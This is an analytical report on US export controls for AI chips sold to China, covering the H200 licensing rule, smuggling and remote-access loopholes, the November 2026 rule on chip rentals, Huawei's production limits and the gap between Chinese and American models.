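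The Trump administration at first tightened the controls further. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, citing the chip's memory and connection speeds. BIS imposed this requirement by letter, without changing the TPP thresholds. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for H20 stock and purchase commitments. Three months later the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

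In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from selling the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 in China, in return for export licences. Nvidia told investors later that month that the government had not published any regulation to put the arrangement into effect. Lawyers pointed out that the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, on which BIS bases its authority, forbids fees for considering a licence application. Security experts worried that earning money from each licence would give the government a reason to grant more of them.

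President Trump went further in December 2025 and announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25% of the sales. Two measures in January 2026 turned this into law.

### The January 2026 H200 rule

The first measure, which BIS published in the Federal Register (2026), moves some chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies easily, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, at about 20,900 and 6,000. The bandwidth limit partly corrects the weakness that the H20 had exposed. According to the rule's summary, the chip must also have already been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, but this condition is not in the amended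 regulation.

The chips must also ship from the United States to a user in China or Macau. Shipments from other countries still face a presumption of denial, as do sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. So Alibaba has a better chance of getting a licence for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Tokyo, perhaps because a Tokyo data centre would be a way around the rule's other conditions.

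Sales to China may not exceed 50% of American sales of the same product. If Nvidia had shipped 600,000 units to customers in the United States (an invented number), it could send up to 300,000 to China. The count runs from the chip's launch to the date of the application, so the allowance stops growing once American customers have moved to newer models. A chip designed only for China, as the H20 was, would have no allowance on this route because it would have no American sales.

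The rule's introduction applies the cap by comparing numbers of units, while the regulation itself compares total TPP. The two methods give the same result if all the units are identical. If Nvidia made a slower variant for China and BIS treated it as the same product, counting TPP would allow more units.

The seller must certify, with data, that the exports will not delay any order for its advanced chips from customers in the United States. It must also certify that they will not take foundry capacity away from chips for American users. The foundry promise also protects other chip companies' customers, but it covers only foundry capacity, not high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which was scarce in 2026. An H200 for China uses HBM that another American designer might have wanted.

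**Customers.** The seller must confirm that the chips are not for military or intelligence users or for weapons programmes, and that no such user will get remote access to them. It must tell BIS how the buyer checks its customers and secures the building. It must also list the buyer's intended cloud customers that are based in, or have parent companies in, China, Russia, Iran and five other places. A buyer that rents out computing power must also promise not to share the parameters of models trained on the chips with anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this promise would stop Alibaba, which runs a cloud business, from publishing an open-weight model it trained on licensed H200s.

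An independent laboratory must check every shipment in the United States before it leaves. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the country, no Chinese owner and no financial interest in the sale. It must confirm that the chips' total processing performance (TPP), memory bandwidth and other specifications are no higher than the seller has declared, and it may do this by testing a sample that it chooses itself. These tests detect chips that are more powerful than declared, but they do not let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) track chips after delivery.

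The second measure is a 25% tariff that President Trump imposed on January 14, 2026, on imports of a narrow group of advanced chips, including the H200 and MI325X. Chips for American data centres and several other domestic uses are exempt. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips bound for China must first enter the United States for testing, where the importer pays the tariff. The government therefore collects its 25% as a tax on imports, which the Constitution allows. Critics say it is effectively an export tax, because these chips enter the country only to be sent abroad again.

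### The arguments over selling the H200

BIS briefly justifies the change in the rule, saying that it is necessary to secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI and that the conditions should keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. President Trump's announcement stressed American jobs, manufacturing and tax revenue. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had made a more strategic argument when he defended the H20 sales in July 2025. He said the United States should sell China enough chips for its developers to become dependent on American technology, while keeping the best chips for itself.

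Lutnick's argument fits the model by Clayton and colleagues, in which a supplier has power when its buyers have only poor substitutes. When Tencent buys an H200, Huawei loses an order. But the argument works only if Chinese buyers neglect the alternatives, and the sudden stop in H20 sales in April 2025 had just given them a reason not to. Dependence is also of little use to a supplier that never intends to threaten a cut-off.

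The main objection to selling H200s to China is the amount of computing power they would provide. An H200 has nearly seven times the TPP of an H20 and, unlike the H20, is good for training large models. China's shortage of advanced chips is among the clearest American advantages in AI, and the volume cap is generous if the aim is to preserve that advantage. The cap is half of American purchases, which for a popular chip could be several hundred thousand units, and it takes no account of how many chips China can make for itself. The H200 also contains a type of HBM that BIS will not readily let a Chinese company buy separately.

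Enforcement is another weak point. BIS inspectors cannot enter a Chinese data centre without the Chinese government's cooperation, so they depend on the buyer's promises, which the seller passes on. Even an honest buyer's promises would be hard to rely on, because Chinese law can require companies to assist the state's intelligence services. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) also alleges that Nvidia asked to use possible chip-smuggling fronts to help with its sales.

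The rule leaves much to officials' judgment, which makes the quality of their review more important. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people, that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals. BIS needs time to assess the customer lists and security plans of large cloud companies, although a fast review can still be careful.

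### What Chinese companies can buy in December 2026

The November 2026 rule tightened several other controls, but Morrison Foerster's list of its changes does not include withdrawing the H200 route. For a civilian buyer in China, the rules on the best-known chips are as follows.

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Licensing position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 4,000 | Below the chip thresholds, but needs a licence since April 2025; BIS has granted some |
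| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | Case-by-case review |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Case-by-case review |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Case-by-case review |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

Under case-by-case review, BIS approved 879,000 of the 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips that companies asked to send to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to licence records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, as reported in Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of firms it believes have ties to the Chinese military. Being on that list does not by itself prevent BIS from granting a licence, because the export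 rules define military users separately.

Far fewer chips had arrived than had been approved. The released entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that exports of H200s to China had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries under Chinese import licences in August, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). The Chinese government had been discouraging its companies from buying the chips, and by then it was limiting the trade more tightly than BIS was.

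## How much restricted computing power still reaches Chinese companies?

A Chinese developer that cannot get a licence for Nvidia's newest chips may still be able to use them. A middleman can order servers for a data centre in Southeast Asia and send them on to China, a practice known as diversion. The developer's subsidiary can buy the chips and run them outside China. The developer can also rent chips in a foreign data centre and use them over the internet.

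Until November 2026, American law usually let Chinese companies rent computing power without a licence, although diverting chips was illegal and selling them to a Chinese company's subsidiary required a licence wherever the subsidiary was. BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion, and again in 2014, that its regulations do not cover the supply of computing power through the cloud, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

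Some of these rentals were large. According to *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026), the British company Nscale gave a Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, access to more than 2,000 B200 chips in Norway. The subsidiary provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. An application to bring the same chips into China would have faced a presumption of denial.

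### What the estimates measure

The research firm SemiAnalysis has published one of the highest estimates of diversion. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips that need more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity have ended up in China. If each chip draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts is enough for 750,000 to 1 million chips. That is about as many as the 879,000 that BIS had approved for sale to China by May 2026.

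SemiAnalysis counts the chips that leave factories and compares them with the data centres it can find outside China. It has consistently found more chips than those data centres can hold. Some of the extra chips could be in warehouses, or in data centres whose owners have not reported them. The firm relies on private sources, so outsiders cannot fully check its estimate.

Its public evidence is trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China. The two governments are recording different things. Suppose a Taiwanese factory ships a server to a buyer in Malaysia, who later sends it to China. Taiwan records an export to Malaysia, the server's destination when it left, while China records an import from Taiwan, where the server was made. Both records are correct, and neither would change if the server contained no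 restricted chips. The gap therefore shows that many servers reach China through other countries, but not that anyone smuggled them.

The same difference could explain part of the gap that Epoch AI found between Chinese and Malaysian records. If a server assembled in Malaysia travels to China through Singapore, China could record it as an import from Malaysia, while Malaysia could record it as an export to Singapore.

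Prices in the public figures suggest that the Malaysian and Indonesian shipments included advanced AI servers, though Nanos and colleagues go too far in calling the figures "infallible". The average value per unit was $350,000 to $450,000, which is about the price of a server with eight advanced AI chips and far more than that of an ordinary server. The average jumped in 2026. Memory prices also rose several-fold in the year to the third quarter, which made ordinary servers more expensive, but probably not by enough to explain an average this high. The price is not enough to establish which chips are inside, whether the seller had a licence or who uses the server now. The figures can also be too low, because smugglers may declare servers as something else.

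SemiAnalysis finds at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in these public statistics for 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that would buy about 220,000 chips, which would need between 0.3 and 0.45 gigawatts. This trade can account for only about a quarter of the 1.5 gigawatts, so the rest must come from earlier years or from routes that the statistics miss. Nanos and colleagues believe that re-exports from the United States are the largest source.

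Other estimates are lower, but they cover earlier years. Epoch AI's figure of more than $3 billion covers only the route through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The wide range reflects how little anyone outside the trade knows. None of these trade-based figures includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

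### What investigators have found

Prosecutors have proved much smaller amounts. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme that exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. That is about a twentieth of Epoch AI's figure for the Malaysian route. Court cases give a minimum estimate, because prosecutors bring only the cases they can prove and smugglers who succeed are rarely prosecuted.

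Purchasing records, unlike customs data, can identify the final user. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reports on purchases by universities that were already under US restrictions.

The biggest open case concerns Megaspeed, a company in Singapore that buys Nvidia chips and builds AI data centres. Press reports put its deals with Nvidia at $12 billion and say some of the chips may have gone to China (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). American officials noticed suspicious activity in 2024. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and a month later Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list (Greenwood and Cameron 2026, *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*). In February 2025, Singapore had begun its own investigation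 into possible false declarations about server purchases.

American officials also visited Megaspeed in Singapore with local police in June 2025, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). The company has since said in its defence that BIS, a Malaysian ministry and Nvidia all inspected its sites over six months and found no evidence of illegal transfers. Nvidia has also said that investigators "debunked" the claims, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). But the Justice Department had meanwhile taken over the case as a criminal investigation, which was still open in November 2026.

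*Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after Nvidia says it cut the company off by putting it on a "no sell" list. Nvidia sells most of its chips through server makers and distributors, so a customer it refuses may find another seller. The imports suggest that a chip designer has limited control over its products once they enter the supply chain, though they do not prove that Megaspeed sent any chips to China.

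Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered questions about Megaspeed before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), he told the senators he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, the first time he had acknowledged such smuggling to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reports that he blamed a "very complicated" supply chain. Senators also asked about his undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, Megaspeed's chief executive until August 2025. The relationship raised doubts about how impartially Nvidia had vetted Megaspeed as a customer. He testified that he had never given her confidential information.

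In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) says he believes Nvidia has not sold restricted chips to any customer that it believed was diverting them, and that he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips. Under the export rules, such a belief is not enough if the seller ignored warning signs, so investigators need to establish which signs Nvidia saw and what it did about them. Huang also writes that no company can stop smuggling alone. Nvidia has appointed a chief compliance officer, set up a board committee on export controls and developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggled chips.

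In Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, listed smuggling, intermediaries in other countries and remote access as ways around the controls. Its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, also blamed the government for letting Nvidia put profit before security.

### The May 2026 guidance on Chinese-owned companies

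For about a year, some Chinese companies may have openly bought restricted chips abroad, because the end of the AI Diffusion Rule had left some sellers unsure whether a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary still needed a licence. A source in the chip supply chain told Reuters that Chinese companies had bought hundreds of thousands of chips this way (Tolomia, 2026, *The U.S. is closing a loophole that let Chinese firms buy*). One anonymous source is weak evidence for so large a number. Adding this figure to the smuggling estimates could also count some chips twice, because subsidiaries may later have sent some of theirs to China.

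BIS confirmed in guidance on May 31, 2026 that the licence requirement had never lapsed, so sales made while the rule was in doubt may have been violations even if the seller misread it. Nvidia said the guidance changed nothing for it, because the Commerce Department had already told it of the requirement by letter.

BIS did not require anyone to switch off or stop servicing chips that were already running. A Chinese subsidiary that had bought 10,000 chips in 2025 could therefore keep using them. The guidance also did not restrict remote access, so a Chinese company that could no longer buy chips in Malaysia could rent them from a Malaysian owner instead.

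### The rule of November 19, 2026

BIS closed most of this last gap with its November rule, which took effect on publication. The rule controls the supply of chips rather than the rental of computing power. A company that exports or re-exports advanced AI chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that a data centre will use them to supply a significant amount of computing power to a Chinese company. The usual definition of knowledge applies, so a seller cannot avoid the rule by not asking who the data centre's tenants are. BIS requires chip exporters and data centres to look into their customers' direct and indirect owners.

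The rule applies the same headquarters test to these customers that BIS applies to chip buyers, and it also covers Macau and the other D:5 countries. ByteDance's subsidiary in Singapore would count as Chinese because its parent is headquartered in China. The rule covers indirect access as well, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by renting the chips through a Singaporean reseller.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), added up over all the chips that the data centre provides to such customers. Nvidia's published speeds give the H100 a TPP of about 15,830. The B200 performs 4,500 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives 36,000. The threshold therefore works out as:

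12,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 758 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s

ByteDance's 2,000 B200s in Norway have a total processing performance of 72,000,000, six times the threshold. But a customer can still train a large model on 758 H100s, which fall just under the threshold. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million processor-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. A cluster of 758 H100s could do the same computing in about five months. The threshold limits how fast a customer can compute, but not how much it computes over a year.

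BIS adds up the chips in "linked data centers", so a provider cannot stay under the limit by dividing a customer's chips between them. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single unit. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

The rule still applies after a chip is sold. If a Norwegian data centre buys 1,000 H100s for European customers and later rents them to a Chinese customer, the owner needs a licence, even though the chips have not moved. Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. If they do not, they "face future export restrictions", which threatens their supply of new chips. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS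 makes "contestable" assertions about whether some of these earlier arrangements were legal.

The Bureau of Industry and Security exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users, because it thinks they pose less of a threat. The exemption could be wide for companies like ByteDance and Alibaba. They could use the same chips to recommend videos during the day and train a language model at night, and the data centre's owner may have trouble telling one use from the other.

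The new licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil is separate and applies even if no Chinese company will use the chips. The hypothetical transactions below show how it works alongside the remote-access control and the exemption for American-owned buyers.

| Transaction | Licence needed under the new rule? |
|---|---|
| A Norwegian data centre buys 1,000 H100s to rent to a Chinese AI developer | Yes, because they exceed the threshold |
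| The same data centre buys 500 for that purpose and has no other Chinese customers | No |
| It buys 1,000 for a Chinese shop's product recommendations | No |
| A Malaysian university buys eight H100s | Yes, because of the country |
| An American cloud company buys 1,000 for its Malaysian site, with no Chinese customers | No, but the seller must report the sale |
| A Chinese developer rents 1,000 H100s in Virginia | No, because nobody exports the chips |

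### Arguments over the rule

The case for the rule is that renting a chip gives a company the same computing power as owning it. BIS already required a licence to sell a B200 to a Chinese company, so it calls the new control a "logical extension". A developer could use rented chips to train models for weapons design, spying or cyberattacks, and American officials would have no more say over those models than if the chips were in Shanghai.

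However, BIS will review the rental licences case by case, while B200s bound for China face a presumption of denial. The difference is sensible because an owner abroad can stop a rental if the customer breaks the conditions.

The same reasoning supports an objection to the rule. If the rule leads Chinese companies to buy smuggled chips instead of renting, the American government loses the chance to see the data centre's customer records and to have the service stopped. How much this matters depends on how easily the companies can replace 2,000 rented chips with smuggled ones. Building a large cluster from smuggled chips would be hard, since it needs matching equipment, maintenance and a steady supply of parts.

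The rule also burdens many companies that have nothing to do with China. A Malaysian start-up must now wait for a licence to buy chips that an American cloud company can install in Malaysia without one. This gives the American company an advantage and the start-up a reason to consider Chinese chips. Operators everywhere must find out who owns their customers. Johnson notes that BIS issued the rule without first asking for public comments. BIS will accept them until January 19, 2027, two months after the rule took effect.

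A harder problem is that BIS may be unable to enforce the rule. It must now process applications from five more countries and decide, before the 90 days run out, on data centres that already serve Chinese customers. It must also find out who is behind the tenants of data centres around the world. Grunewald and Fist noted in 2025 that BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Megaspeed was visited by American officials and investigated in two countries, which is far more attention than an ordinary buyer would receive. More than a year later, the authorities had still not said whether it diverted any chips.

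BIS hopes to get help with enforcement from other governments, partly by threatening them. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond by restricting imports from them, requiring more licences or downgrading their status under American export rules. Pressing these governments could work better than relying on BIS inspections, because a government such as Malaysia's has many more officials in its own country than BIS does. It could also strain relations with countries that the United States wants as customers and partners.

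The administration does not seem fully united. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. It is unusual for an agency to point this out about a rule it must enforce. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports that officials disagree over how to regulate chip sales abroad.

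### Early effects and the Remote Access Security Act

Nvidia had started to limit rentals before the rule appeared. It told its overseas cloud partners to keep at least 51% of their business non-Chinese, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). Downing also reports that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had risen to $2.8 million. The increase suggests that smugglers were not bringing in enough chips to meet demand, but it doesn't show how many they brought in.

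The rule disrupted orders within its first two weeks. Nanos and colleagues collect reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not ship servers already on order. Some data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had put loans for such projects on hold. Companies were reacting to uncertainty as much as to the rule itself. Some of the orders may resume once BIS starts granting licences, and the chips that operators sell will go to other users, who may or may not be easier to check.

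The rule cannot apply to a Chinese company that rents chips located in the United States, because those chips never leave the country. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may also build data centres there and use them from abroad. The Remote Access Security Act would address this by letting BIS regulate remote access directly instead of through chip exports. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but it was still not law on December 4. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

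## Have the controls held back Chinese AI?

Chinese companies own about 5% of the world's AI computing power, yet their best models trail the best American ones by months rather than years. Supporters of the American controls emphasise China's shortage of chips, while critics emphasise the quality of its models and Huawei's growing sales, which they think the controls have boosted.

### The case for denying chips

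With fewer chips, a developer must train a smaller model, run fewer experiments to learn how to train it, or serve fewer people. A shortage also limits how many copies of a model China can run at once, so even if a Chinese model were as good as an American one, Chinese companies and agencies could use fewer AI agents for research, hacking or weapons design.

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, adds that China's disadvantage is growing. It compares Nvidia's and Huawei's published roadmaps and finds that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's and will be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. If that is right, the United States can extend its lead simply by keeping the controls in place.

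The military case is weaker. A weapons project may need only a few thousand chips, and the Chinese government can give its own projects priority, so a national shortage would hurt Moonshot or Alibaba long before it hurt the army. Denying China chips matters more for military work that needs a lot of computing power, such as cyberattacks by thousands of AI agents, or that depends on the best commercial models.

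### The case for selling them

Jensen Huang called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. The strongest reason to worry about this loss is its effect on CUDA, the system developers use to program Nvidia's chips. AI developers push the chips to their limits and find faults, which Nvidia then fixes, and the improved system attracts more developers.

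Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is years behind, but Epoch AI thinks Chinese developers could improve it in the same way. The controls push them to do more of their work on Huawei's chips, and because chips are scarce, they have a reason to get as much as possible out of each one. The developers may also share more technical detail with Huawei than American developers share with Nvidia. If CANN becomes good enough, Huawei could sell chips and software around the world, and threatening to withhold Nvidia's chips would be much less effective.

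DeepSeek's experience supports this part of the argument. The company tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but the two companies could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Because it still had Nvidia chips, DeepSeek did not have to keep working on the problems with Huawei's chips.

The claim that bans give Huawei more revenue is less convincing for 2026, because Huawei cannot get enough memory to meet demand. For now, an imported H200 mostly adds to China's computing power rather than replacing a Huawei chip. If all 879,000 chips that BIS had approved for China by May 2026 were H200s, they would provide about as much computing power as Huawei's entire output for the year. Some were probably weaker chips, so the true amount is likely smaller.

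### How China limits its own purchases

The Chinese government has not let its companies buy every chip that the United States would sell them. In 2025 it discouraged purchases of the H20, after accusing Nvidia of hiding functions in the chip. In November of that year, Reuters reported that the government had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel their orders for them.

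The government also makes domestic chips cheaper to use. Huawei's chips need more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work, and the Financial Times reported in 2025 that some provinces were cutting power bills by up to half for data centres with Chinese chips. A national investment fund for the chip industry raised another 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, in 2024. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* quotes Gerard DiPippo of the research organisation RAND, who expects such support to continue even if China's economy grows slowly.

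When the United States opened the way for H200 sales, President Trump's adviser David Sacks complained that China was "rejecting" the chip (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). The Chinese government licenses imports case by case, so it can give its leading developers some of the chips they want for training while keeping most of the market for Huawei and its domestic competitors. This policy also weakens the American case for selling, because China cannot become dependent on chips it refuses to buy.

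Huawei has gained most from this policy and from the American controls. It overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power in the year to April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which attributes the change to the halt in H20 exports. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Huawei's Eric Xu has since said Ascend chips outsell Nvidia's in China, though the company admits that Nvidia's share is hard to measure. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports that analysts expect Chinese designers to reach that share. Cambricon is the other main winner, according to Deng's *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (2026). But Huawei's share can rise just because Nvidia sells less, so these figures do not show whether China has enough chips.

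### What Huawei can produce

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. The difference in computing power is much larger. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 8,000, about half that of an H100. Nvidia's average chip in 2026 has the computing power of nearly four H100s. In total, Huawei's output is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. At the ends of Epoch AI's confidence intervals most favorable to Huawei, the share rises to 6%.

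The estimate divides Huawei's production by the memory that each chip uses:

| Ascend model | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese HBM. The total leaves out chips from Cambricon, Alibaba and other Chinese designers, but these companies compete with Huawei for the same memory.

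**Chipmaking tools.** SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, cannot buy EUV machines. Instead, it uses older machines to print fine patterns in several passes, which is slower, more expensive and more error-prone. Its best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its new Rubin chips. Epoch AI does not expect China to have its own EUV machines until after 2030.

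A large piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect than a small one, so Huawei made its processor pieces smaller as it relied more on SMIC. The 910C has two pieces of about 665 square millimetres each, and the newer 950 has two of about 400, so the 950 has less computing power. Many of the 910C's pieces came from TSMC. According to The Decoder, SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had stockpiled 2.9 million of the TSMC pieces despite the controls, enough for at most 1.45 million chips.

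SMIC's limits affect the quality of Huawei's chips more than their number. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s in the table need about 2.1 million pieces of silicon. A standard wafer holds roughly 140 pieces of that size, so SMIC would need about 15,000 wafers if every piece worked, or 30,000 if only half did. Either total is modest for a year's production at a large foundry.

**Memory.** HBM is the tighter limit on the number of chips. Before the United States restricted HBM exports in December 2024, Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks, enough for 1 to 2 million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects this stock to run out in 2026. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, used 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and will use 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. But it takes about five months to turn a wafer into a finished AI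 chip, so much of the 2026 expansion will not increase Huawei's output until 2027.

Epoch AI separates the effect of the memory shortage from that of Huawei's weaker chips. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers, and it pairs each gigabyte with 2.7 times as much computing power. Together, these advantages let Nvidia produce nearly 200 times as much computing power as Huawei could with Chinese HBM alone. By 2028 Nvidia's memory advantage falls to 11-fold, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte grows to 9-fold, so it would still produce about 100 times as much. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese suppliers in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would reach only 11% of Nvidia's output.

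Huawei is more competitive at running models than at training them. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, Nvidia's chip provides 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar, but the two have the same memory bandwidth per dollar, which often determines how fast a chip can generate text. Huawei also plans to link 8,192 chips into a single system, compared with Nvidia's 72, though data travelling between distant chips in Huawei's system may have to pass through congested links.

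In September 2026 Huawei presented a faster roadmap that aims for a sevenfold improvement over two generations of chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) still expects Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia through 2030. Forecasts about Chinese chips have been wrong before. Less than a year after the first controls, *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023) declared that the controls had failed. But by 2025 SemiAnalysis, which published the article, was describing the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei's real problem.

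The figures suggest that the controls on tools and HBM severely restrict China's own production. They provide less evidence about the controls on finished chips, which are a separate decision. The United States could sell China H200s and still deny SMIC and CXMT the machines they need, and the January 2026 rule roughly does this.

### China's share of the world's computing power

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power in the world's leading AI chips, and Epoch AI found that their share had been falling. Google owned about 25%, equivalent to 5 million H100s. The estimate for China leaves out smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Epoch AI separately estimates that smuggled chips have the computing power of about 660,000 H100s. Including them would raise China's share to 8 or 9%.

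The falling share fits the case for denial, but American spending would have reduced it even without controls. Private AI investment in the United States reached $285.9 billion, according to a summary of Stanford's annual survey in Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Chinese developers have much less revenue than their American rivals, so they would probably have bought fewer chips anyway.

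### How far behind are the models?

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the best American models. It gave the models tasks in five areas: hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then scored them with a method from school testing, which estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question at the same time. The probability p that a model solves a task is

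p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the difficulty of the task.

CAISI scores models' ability on a scale where a 200-point lead triples the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. That 460-point lead multiplies the odds by about 12, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 has a 50% chance of solving. The lead varied greatly between tests.

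| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 97% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, non-public) | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

DeepSeek's own results, on tests it chose, put the model level with American models released only two months earlier. CAISI's estimate is more convincing because it committed to its set of tests before seeing the results and included some that developers could not have trained on. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, so outside confirmation is useful. Epoch AI provides some with its own index of model capabilities, on which Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months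 since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

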